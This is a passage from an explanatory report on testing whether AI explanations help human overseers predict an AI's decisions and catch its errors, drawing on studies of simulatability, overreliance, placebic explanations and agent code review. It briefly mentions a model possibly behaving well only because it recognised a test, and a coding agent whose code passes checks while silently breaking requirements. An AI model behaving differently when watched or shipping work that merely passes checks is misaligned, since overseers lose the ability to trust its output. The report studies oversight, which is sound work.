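No tool helped any of the predictors, and both autoencoders made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. In a closer look at 479 edits that mattered, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the cause in only three.

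Descriptions that don't identify the cause of a model's behavior can mislead the predictor. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had correctly leaned towards predicting that the change would matter.

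The same kinds of tool have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, so the result does not show that the tools are useless. Running the edit answers these particular questions without any tool, but the researchers see the test as a substitute for harder questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised that it was being tested. No people took part, but a busy overseer is unlikely to get much more from the same outputs than three strong models did.

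### How closely models match people

Agreement with people depends on the model and the task. Chen and colleagues measured it on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Task | Two people | GPT-4 and a person | GPT-3.5 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Choosing the more helpful reply | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but GPT-3.5 did not. Using GPT-4 in place of people for the replies is still a little worrying, because people barely agreed with each other about them, so they were easy to match. The workers also had instructions to predict only what followed from the explanation, and overseers without such a rule might be harder to imitate.

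Hong and Roth's first study suggests that they are. Its participants simply predicted GPT-4's answers, and a model's predictions matched theirs 60.1 per cent of the time without explanations and 59.1 per cent with them. A coin toss would match 50 per cent of the time. People were right 63.4 per cent of the time with explanations. If a model were right 80 per cent of the time and its mistakes had nothing to do with theirs, it would agree with them in

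0.80 × 0.634 + 0.20 × 0.366 ≈ 0.58

or 58 per cent of cases. Agreement of 59 per cent is therefore little evidence that the model was reasoning as people do.

The gains differed even more. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker of two model judges, 15 for the stronger one and 2 for people. These figures aren't fully comparable, because people saw only a subset of GPT-4's explanations. The models could also apparently decline to predict, while people had to guess, so an explanation might have raised a model's score just by making it more willing to answer. Still, a developer who saw only the models' results would greatly overestimate how much the explanations helped people.

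Some model predictors may hardly use the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that many of their predictions were the same with or without one. When asked to predict how another model would classify a text's sentiment, the predictors mostly gave the correct sentiment. They were doing the task themselves, which predicts the other model well except when it makes a mistake. Four predictors showed this pattern, so agreement between several models does not rule it out. As with human predictors, testing them on cases that the AI gets wrong would expose the problem.

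Models may be better at ranking explanations than at reproducing people's scores. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) had 14 models act as participants in adapted versions of five human studies. The explanations in these studies were meant to improve an AI system, teach people, help them decide when to rely on an AI, persuade them to follow advice, or recommend films. The models' rankings averaged 0.65 on a scale from −1 (the reverse of people's ranking) to 1 (the same ranking). GPT-5 mini averaged 0.88 and Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.31.

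This is encouraging, but three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, half of which give a positive score, so a positive score in one of those studies means little by itself. The models did worst on persuading people to follow advice, where they averaged 0.51, and on improving an AI system, where they averaged 0.57 and two Claude models scored −0.5. The teaching study was the closest to a prediction test, because people learned about blood alcohol from explanations and then made predictions about new cases. The models averaged 0.71 on it, but it compared only three conditions.

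Kenny and colleagues compare models to badly calibrated thermometers to explain why a model can rank explanations correctly even when its scores are wrong. Two thermometers that both read too high can still show which room is warmer. A model will rank two explanations correctly if its errors on them differ by less than their true scores do.

Suppose credit managers correctly predict 63 per cent of the loan rule's decisions with one draft of the explanation and 78 per cent with another, while a model scores 88 and 94 per cent with the same drafts. The model's scores are 25 points too high for the first draft and 16 too high for the second. These errors differ by 9 points, which is less than the 15-point gap between the managers' scores, so the model's scores still rank the drafts correctly. If the managers had scored only 66 per cent with the better draft, the same errors would have reversed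 the ranking.

### When a stand-in is acceptable

A bank can reasonably use a model to choose between very different drafts of an explanation, or to find explanations that are likely to mislead. If several strong models predict wrongly after reading an explanation, the bank has a good reason to examine it before giving it to anyone. But the bank should not use a model to decide whether its credit managers understand the rule well enough to approve loans. That decision depends on the managers' actual scores, which models reproduce badly, so the bank still has to test the managers even if the models predict correctly.

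Even for choosing between drafts, the bank should first compare the model with a sample of people:

1. Choose about 100 cases like those the managers will face. Include plenty of each must-pass type, and some where the AI is wrong.
2. Have at least three people predict the AI's output in each case, with and without the explanation. They should be managers or people with similar knowledge.
3. Give the model the same material and instructions. If people have to guess, so should the model.
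4. Compare the model's predictions with people's, and compare how much the explanation changed each.
5. Repeat the comparison for each important type of case.

Researchers who use models to label data have developed formal versions of the fourth step. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares a model with each human annotator and makes an allowance for the model being cheaper. The model can replace people if, with this allowance, it does significantly better than at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a panel that includes a model agrees about as well as an all-human panel. The test works even if different people judged different cases, and about 100 cases are often enough. The paper recommends always reporting how well people agree with each other, because if they hardly agree, a model that matches them is only weak evidence that it can replace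 them.

*AltRA-Test* cannot detect errors that a model shares with people. That is a weakness when the aim is correct labels, but a stand-in for an overseer should make the same errors as the overseer. For the same reason, the bank should not choose the model that predicts the loan rule most accurately. If managers are right 78 per cent of the time, a model that is right 94 per cent of the time is a poor substitute, because testing with it will not reveal many of the problems the managers have.

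High overall agreement can also hide poor agreement on the cases that matter most. Suppose the model's predictions match those of most managers in 85 of 100 cases. They match in 76 of the 80 cases with salaried applicants, but in only 9 of the 20 with seasonal workers, because the model always applies the three-month limit and the managers often forget it. The bank could use this model to compare explanations for salaried applicants, but it would need people to test any explanation of what happens to Dana.

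The bank still needs this human sample even if it collects a hundred responses from a model. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses recovered about 93 per cent of the comparisons in a model's own full results. That shows how stable the model's ranking is, but the ranking can still differ from people's. The bank should also repeat the human comparison whenever it changes the model, the style of explanation or the kind of case. A newer model will probably predict the rule better than the old one, and could therefore match the managers less well.

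## Testing whether explanations help people catch the AI's errors

A credit manager who correctly predicts that the loan rule will wrongly refuse Dana might still approve the refusal. She might assume the rule is right, or be too busy to compare its decision with the bank's lending policy. An error-catching test measures what she does. To find out whether explanations help, the tester shows them to only some people and counts how many right and wrong outputs each group accepts.

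*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) measures overreliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. The opposite mistake, rejecting a right answer, is underreliance. An explanation can reduce one and increase the other, so the test needs a separate score for each.

### Running the test

Suppose the bank adds a one-sentence explanation to each of the rule's decisions and wants to know whether it helps managers catch the bad ones. It could test them like this:

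1. Collect 50 applications and have experienced lenders decide each one from the full file. In this example, they agree with the rule on 40 and find it wrong on 10.
2. Check that people working alone don't usually make the same mistakes as the rule.
3. Choose at random which managers see explanations. Both groups see the rule's decisions.
4. Shuffle the applications, and don't tell managers how many decisions are wrong.
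5. Have each manager accept or reject every decision, then score the 40 right ones and the 10 wrong ones separately.

The first step needs care because a loan can go bad without anyone having made a mistake. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. A tester who scores by outcome would call accepting the advice appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether people rely on the AI when they should expect it to do better than they would themselves. A simpler solution for the bank is to call a decision wrong only if the file and the lending policy show that it is.

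The second step separates overreliance from ordinary human error. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) started with 30 short biographies of people whose profession an AI had got wrong. Twelve volunteers labelled them without seeing the AI's answers, and their most common answer matched the AI's for 11 biographies. The researchers dropped those 11 because someone who agreed with the AI about them might have made the same mistake alone. The bank could have a third group of managers decide the applications without seeing the rule's decisions. That would also show whether the rule makes managers worse at the cases it gets wrong.

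The number of wrong decisions limits how precise the test can be. With ten managers in each group, each group has 100 chances to catch an error. If one group catches 60 and the other 35, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.13

or at least 13 points either way. If only two of the 50 decisions were wrong, the margin would be 30 points, and the bank could not be confident that a 25-point difference was real.

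### How accuracy can rise while error-catching falls

Here are invented results for the bank's test:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong decisions accepted (overreliance) | 40% | 65% |
| Wrong decisions caught | 60% | 35% |

Each decision is either an approval or a refusal, so a manager who rejects a wrong one has found the right answer. Her overall accuracy is therefore the average of the first and third rows, weighted by how often the rule is right. The rule is right 80 per cent of the time, so accuracy is

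without explanations: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.80

with explanations: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.83

With the explanations, the managers catch only 35 per cent of the rule's errors instead of 60, even though catching errors is the reason for having managers review its decisions. Accuracy still rises from 80 to 83 per cent, so a bank that looked only at accuracy would adopt the explanations.

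With a rule that is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same behaviour gives a different result:

without explanations: 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.75

with explanations: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.71

The explanations now lower accuracy from 75 to 71 per cent. They raise accuracy by 10 points when the rule is right and lower it by 25 when the rule is wrong, so they improve overall accuracy only if the rule is right more than 25/(10 + 25), or about 71 per cent, of the time. The bank should therefore judge the explanations using the rule's accuracy on the cases that managers will see. If the bank handles clear cases automatically and sends managers only the doubtful ones, that accuracy could be much lower than the rule's overall accuracy.

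Even at 80 per cent, the gain in accuracy might not benefit the bank. In every 100 applications, the explanations lead managers to accept eight more right decisions but miss five more wrong ones. If missing an error costs the bank more than 1.6 times as much as rejecting a right decision, the explanations cost it more than they save.

These managers have become more willing to accept both right and wrong decisions, which could also happen if their boss told them to trust the rule. Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") to separate willingness to accept decisions from the ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones. It converts each acceptance rate to a position on a standard bell curve, then subtracts the position for wrong decisions from the position for right ones. A useful explanation should raise d′. Here d′ is 1.29 without explanations and 1.26 with them, so the explanations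 have given managers almost no help in deciding which decisions to trust.

### What explanations did in experiments

In the many early studies that seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions, the AI was usually much better at the task than the people were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with an AI that gave explanations. The AI alone scored 87.0 per cent, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

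Bansal's team therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer LSAT questions. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, since showing a percentage is an easy alternative to explaining.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks either, even though experts wrote the ones for the LSAT. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was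 wrong, and the two effects cancelled out.

The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports participants' scores separately for questions where the AI's advice was right and questions where it was wrong. In the experiment, 257 Chinese medical students each answered 15 questions about which of five medicines to prescribe. They divided 100 percentage points among the options, saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. A randomly chosen half also saw GPT-4o's reasons. The model was right on 73 per cent of questions, and the students had averaged 62 per cent on an earlier test. The table shows the percentage they finally gave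 to the right medicine.

| Student's first choice | GPT-4o's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | Right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| All students | Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong, for a net gain of 3.3 points. If those effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy for any model that was right more than about 44 per cent of the time. But they lowered accuracy most among students who had answered correctly before seeing wrong advice, and overseers in that position are the most likely to catch the error.

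The advice itself may have done more damage than the explanations. Students who had first chosen the right medicine kept that answer only 35.7 per cent of the time after seeing wrong advice without reasons. Comparing only AI advice with and without explanations would not reveal this effect, which is another reason to include a group without any AI.

Khanna and colleagues also conclude that probabilities make explanations more harmful. Among students who saw a single recommendation, explanations lowered accuracy from 10.4 to 7.3 per cent when the AI's advice was wrong. Among students who saw two options with probabilities, explanations lowered it from 18.2 to 11.6 per cent. The second fall is 3.5 points larger, but the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points. Students who saw probabilities also did better on wrong advice whether or not they saw an explanation. These results are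 weak evidence for hiding an AI's uncertainty from overseers.

The content of an explanation also matters. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Everyone saw both right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation and with and without links to sources. The explanations gave details supporting the answer, whether or not those details reflected how the model had reached it.

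Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. These contradictions occurred naturally in the models' responses, so the responses containing them may have differed in other ways too. Still, an average over all explanations can hide that some expose errors and others conceal them.

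### Which form of help worked best for fact-checkers

The Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues compared more kinds of help than any of these. It focused on 280 AI-written sentences that the fact-checking AI was unsure about and judged correctly only 60.5 per cent of the time. One group of raters worked alone and nine others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often raters were right in six of the ten groups.

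| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse |
| All of these and the AI's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse |
| Two sets of arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

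Quoted evidence with search results was the only form of help that significantly improved raters' accuracy overall, and the only one that helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. The small gain when the AI was wrong could be chance. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right, but did enough harm when it was wrong to cancel the gain. The opposing arguments may have failed because raters ignored them, as they were about twice as long as any other form of help.

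The AI and the raters did best when they divided the work. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict where it was confident and used the majority verdict of raters with quoted evidence elsewhere. This combination was right about 91.3 per cent of all the sentences in the study, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone and 89.3 per cent for raters without help. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using these same sentences, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

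In a later round with the same pool of raters, quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were alone. Raters without help judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. A bank should therefore repeat its test once managers have some experience with the rule, because an explanation that helped them at first could later make them less accurate.

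### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people don't always defer to an AI that explains itself, but weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In many studies, checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, so people have little reason to check. This was probably true for the medical students, who needed much the same knowledge to judge GPT-4o's argument for a drug as to choose the drug themselves.

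The researchers tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the true exit from a maze among four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The AI's explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it had chosen. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could catch the mistake by following the path.

In the first study, 340 people solved mazes of three sizes. Explanations made no clear difference to overreliance on the AI in the small and medium mazes, but they reduced it in the largest, which were 50 squares wide, and raised overall accuracy there. Following a highlighted path through a maze that size is much quicker than solving it alone.

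The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right", which contained the same information but required people to trace the route themselves. People given the directions accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. The effort needed to use an explanation therefore mattered as well as its content.

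In the third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Based on the formula for a perfect score in a small test, up to 18 per cent of people might still accept one at some point.

In the fourth study, which used the largest mazes, 114 people earned a bonus of one cent for each correct answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. In the fifth study, 76 people valued an explanation more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

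These studies are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but mazes are an unusually favourable test case. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw in its explanation, and everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall. A language model can give a wrong answer with no visible flaw in its explanation.

Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In the experiments they reviewed, explanations helped a human-AI team beat both the person alone and the AI alone only when they made this checking possible. In a few other experiments, the team beat both with or without explanations. A quotation from a trusted source can show that a factual answer is right, but even an accurate list of the factors behind a prediction that someone will reoffend can't show that the prediction is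 right.

An explanation may let people confirm a right answer but not rule out a wrong one. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, its reasoning is bad, but another route might lead to the same exit. Rejecting the answer because of the bad path could therefore be a mistake, and a person who wants to know whether the answer is right still has to solve the maze.

By this argument, an explanation can help with a single decision without being faithful. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 misdescribes how it added 36 and 59, but a reader can follow the steps and confirm that the answer is 95. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do. Overseers need that knowledge to anticipate new kinds of failure, and tests on individual decisions don't measure it.

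Hard decisions are not always hard because they take a lot of work. A medical scan can be quick to read and still leave the diagnosis unclear. Zhang and colleagues studied this kind of difficulty with 200 people, who read short biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five. About half of them also saw the words that had influenced the AI most. To measure difficulty, the researchers looked at how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

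difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people are spread evenly over the five professions. If 84 per cent choose the same profession, the score is 0.2.

On easy biographies, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who did not. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared for the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who were unsure of the answer had nothing to check the explanation against. The statistical evidence for the pattern is modest, since it was barely significant for acceptance of wrong answers (P = 0.039) and not significant for accuracy (P = 0.118). Their suggestion also fits the results for quoted evidence and sources, which gave people something besides their own opinion to check the AI against.

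The bank can use this when it writes explanations. Two explanations can both describe the rule accurately, but only one may make its error easy to find. "Refused because repayments exceed 35 per cent of income" sounds like sensible lending and gives the manager nothing to check. "Refused because deposits from December to February were €0", next to a chart of Dana's deposits over the past year, would let the manager see within seconds that the rule had ignored a whole season's earnings.

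### Catching errors in an agent's work

An overseer of an AI agent may have no single answer to accept or reject. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this situation by having 36 people each use a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the required checks in two. In the other two it contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. The study did not vary explanations, so it shows how people miss errors but not whether explaining the code would help people catch them.

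People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They had given high confidence ratings to 79 per cent of the ones they missed. The researchers traced what people did in each task, which shows where the 43 failures happened:

| What the person did | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
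| Tested a particular risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance when it should have been zero. Most people made some extra effort to check, so a tester who only counted checks would have thought that oversight was working. An explanation might help more if it listed what the checks had left untested, though nobody tried that here.

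The order of the tasks may have mattered too. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so this is only weak evidence that a failure makes people alert for a short time. Even so, a bank that put all ten wrong decisions next to each other could overestimate how many its managers would catch in ordinary work. People also fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first half of the study and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen their first-half results. This suggests that taking the test can itself make people more careful.

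### What a missed error shows about understanding

If a manager accepts the refusal of Dana's loan, she may not know that the rule looks at only three months of deposits, or she may know this but not have looked at Dana's deposits. The maze study with bonuses shows that the second possibility is real. The same people, with the same kind of help from the AI, caught more errors when they earned more for it. Higher pay could not have improved the explanations, so they must have been able to catch some of the errors they missed when the bonus was one cent.

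To separate the two causes, the tester can have managers review again the errors they missed. Suppose the managers who saw explanations missed 65 of the 100 errors they were shown. The tester mixes those 65 decisions with 65 correct ones, tells the managers that about half are wrong, and gives them plenty of time. If they now catch 45 of the 65 errors and reject only five of the correct decisions, most of the 45 were probably errors they could recognise but had not looked for. The correct decisions are necessary because managers who had become suspicious of everything would also catch more errors.

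That leaves 20 errors that managers missed even when they were looking. The tester can ask the managers to explain how the rule calculates income in these cases and to predict its decision for a similar applicant. A manager who cannot do either lacks the facts about how the rule works. One who can do both but still thinks the refusal is right understands the rule, but may not know the lending policy well enough to see why the decision is wrong.

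Catching an error does not prove understanding either. People who saw the path turn blue could catch the error without knowing anything about how the AI searched a maze.

The bank's response should depend on which cause is more common. If managers can find most of the missed errors once they are warned to look, explaining the rule more clearly will not help much. They need fewer cases, more time, or explanations that are quicker to check. If they still miss the errors after a warning, the bank should find out which facts they lack and add those to the explanation or to their training.

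## Checking that a test can tell good explanations from bad ones

People can score well on a test of understanding for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Suppose the bank's managers predict the loan rule's decisions for ten applicants, nine with steady salaries and one seasonal worker. A manager who knows that the rule averages deposits over three months could get all ten right. A manager who read the false explanation that it averages them over twelve months could still get nine right, because a steady salary has the same average over either period. If the test left out the seasonal worker, both managers would get the same score, and the bank could adopt the false explanation without noticing.

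To find out whether a test has this weakness, the tester can run it on explanations whose quality is already known. Each explanation needs a separate group of people, because people can't forget one explanation before being tested on another.

| What the group reads | Example for the loan rule | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Only some of the rule's past decisions | How much people can work out for themselves |
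| An empty explanation | "The rule asks about income because it needs to know the applicant's income" | Whether the information helps, or just having something to read |
| A wrong explanation | "The rule averages deposits over twelve months" | Whether it matters that the explanation is true |
| An expert's explanation | "Only the last three months of deposits count, so look out for seasonal pay" | Whether a good explanation can raise scores on this test |

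The expert's explanation helps in interpreting a disappointing result. In the bank's hypothetical test of 20 managers, the AI's explanation raised correct predictions only from 61 to 63 per cent. Either the explanation was poor or the test could not detect a good one. If managers who read the expert's explanation predict correctly 80 per cent of the time, the AI's explanation is probably at fault. If they also score 63 per cent, the bank should check its questions before blaming the AI, though the expert's explanation could also be poor.

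### Empty explanations

The idea of an empty explanation goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed without hearing a reason, and 94 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93 per cent also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. Psychologists call such reasons placebic, after the placebo in drug trials.

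Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, ten in each group, used it to plan meals for a fictional mother who disliked salad. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third saw real ones, which mentioned calories and nutritional values. Two people in the first group felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with eight in the placebic group and six in the group that saw real explanations. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the first group chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

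With ten people per group, these figures are only suggestive, and some of the real explanations contained barely more information than the placebic ones. Still, they support Eiband and colleagues' recommendation to compare explanations with a placebic baseline as well as with no explanation. Without the placebic baseline, a tester could attribute an effect to an explanation's content when any explanation would have had the same effect.

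Eiband's participants never had to show what they had understood. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested understanding in an experiment that taught people two chess tactics. Participants first practised on puzzles in which an AI agent recommended moves, then solved up to five more alone. For one puzzle, the placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous," and the informative one was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Participants scored higher if they solved a puzzle quickly and with few mistakes.

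| Explanations during practice | Score in practice | Score alone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | −7.3% |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 | −21.3% |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 | +2.2% |

During practice, the people given placebic explanations had the highest average score, so a tester who stopped there would have ranked these empty explanations first. Once the agent was gone, the same people did worst, and significantly worse than those given informative explanations. A tester could not have learned this from the questionnaire, because satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

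The chess result calls for some caution. The researchers excluded attempts in which people did not finish the puzzle, took more than five minutes or answered wrongly more than ten times, leaving 208 of the solo test's 371 attempts. These rules remove careless attempts, but they may also remove the people who had learned least. The advantage of informative explanations over none was also not significant.

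Shymanski's later experiment, with three groups of 63 people, gives a cleaner comparison. Participants chose the age at which a person should claim their US Social Security pension to receive the most money. They practised on ten cases, seeing the best answer after each, then did ten more without help. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that this "produces the most benefits in the long run". The informative one was that the person would live a long time, so it was worth waiting for higher monthly payments.

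On the solo test, people who had read informative explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for placebic explanations and 2.87 for none. The informative group did significantly better than the placebic group. Its smaller error than the no-explanation group fell just short of significance (P = 0.07), but it earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than that group. Placebic explanations were statistically equivalent to none, meaning the data ruled out a difference of more than half a year. Yet people were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were placebic or informative.

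In both experiments, empty explanations taught people no more than no explanation did. A bank that measures only what managers can do without the AI probably needs only a no-explanation group for comparison. If it also measures confidence, satisfaction or performance with the AI present, it needs a group that gets empty explanations as well, because empty explanations can raise those measures.

### Making a model defend the wrong answer

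Chen and colleagues used deliberately wrong explanations to check their prediction test. They took yes-or-no questions that a model had answered correctly and made it explain the wrong answer instead. A model that had answered that eagles can fly, for example, would have had to explain why they cannot. Predictions based on these forced explanations were right only 38.2 per cent of the time, compared with 83.4 per cent for predictions based on the model's normal explanations.

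A coin toss would be right about half the time, so the forced explanations were misleading. This is good evidence that the predictions depended on the content of the explanations, because both scores would have been high if common sense had produced most of the right answers.

It is also an easy check to pass, because the two explanations argue for opposite answers. A test could separate them by 45 points and still miss the difference between a good explanation and a slightly worse one, which is what matters to a bank choosing between two drafts. To find the smallest difference a test can detect, the tester has to make explanations worse by small, known amounts.

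### How wrong an explanation has to be

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 200 people. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Participants saw wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each in class A or class B. Each line contained a small bump, which pointed up for one class and down for the other. Random peaks and dips of similar size made the bump hard to spot, so the researchers added a coloured band as an explanation of which part of the line the AI had relied on.

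The researchers used no real AI and built the lines themselves, so they knew exactly where the band belonged and could shift it by a chosen amount. For one group, the band covered the whole bump. For the others, it covered 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the bump, and the rest of the band lay over a meaningless stretch of line. All participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then made predictions for 20 more without it.

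| Share of the band in the right place | People | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so moving the band by 30 per cent was enough to remove most of what people had gained from it. Moving it further made no meaningful difference. Baer and colleagues suggest that understanding collapses at a threshold between 100 and 70 per cent, but the flat part of the curve is weak evidence for that, because people at 54 per cent were already close to guessing.

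The experiment could not settle whether a 15 per cent error matters. The fall of 6.6 points might be chance, but the true fall could also be as large as 15 points. The researchers had planned for scores to vary less between people than they did. With the variation they found, a new experiment would need roughly

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.237² + 0.179²) / 0.066² ≈ 125

people in each of the two groups. Here 0.237 and 0.179 are the standard deviations of the two groups' scores and 0.066 is the difference between their averages. The other two numbers come from the bell curve, for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size. A bank with 20 managers has no hope of detecting a flaw this small from average scores.

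The averages also combine results from two kinds of reader. With a perfect band, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the lines correctly, while many of the others were close to guessing. With 70 or 55 per cent of the band in place, nobody got more than 75 per cent right. Errors in the explanation mostly reduced the number of people who understood it at all. Only 12 of the 23 successful people described the right pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two described none. Some of the nine may have found the pattern hard to put into words.

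Self-reports were least useful when the explanations were worst. When only 55 per cent of the band was in the right place, 37 per cent of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent when the band was perfect. People's ratings were somewhat related to their accuracy with the perfect band, but almost unrelated to it with the others.

Baer and colleagues did not include a group that saw no band. Comparing the results with guessing is a reasonable substitute because the bumps were hard to see, but it can't show whether a misplaced band was merely useless or drew people's attention away from the bump. The percentages also don't carry over to written explanations. An explanation of the loan rule could have nine true sentences and one false one, and if the false one is about the three months of deposits, the manager will still get Dana's case wrong.

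### Right answers with wrong explanations

An overseer who accepts an AI's correct answer passes an error-catching test even if the explanation is wrong. The harm from a wrong explanation may appear only when the overseer has to work alone. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested for this harm by having 160 people sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received from GPT-4o, then six new ones alone. To produce wrong explanations, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to give reasons that did not fit its answer, such as features typical of Art Deco for a building it called Art Nouveau.

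| Help with the twelve buildings | Correct with help | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| The AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| The answer and a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| The answer and a wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

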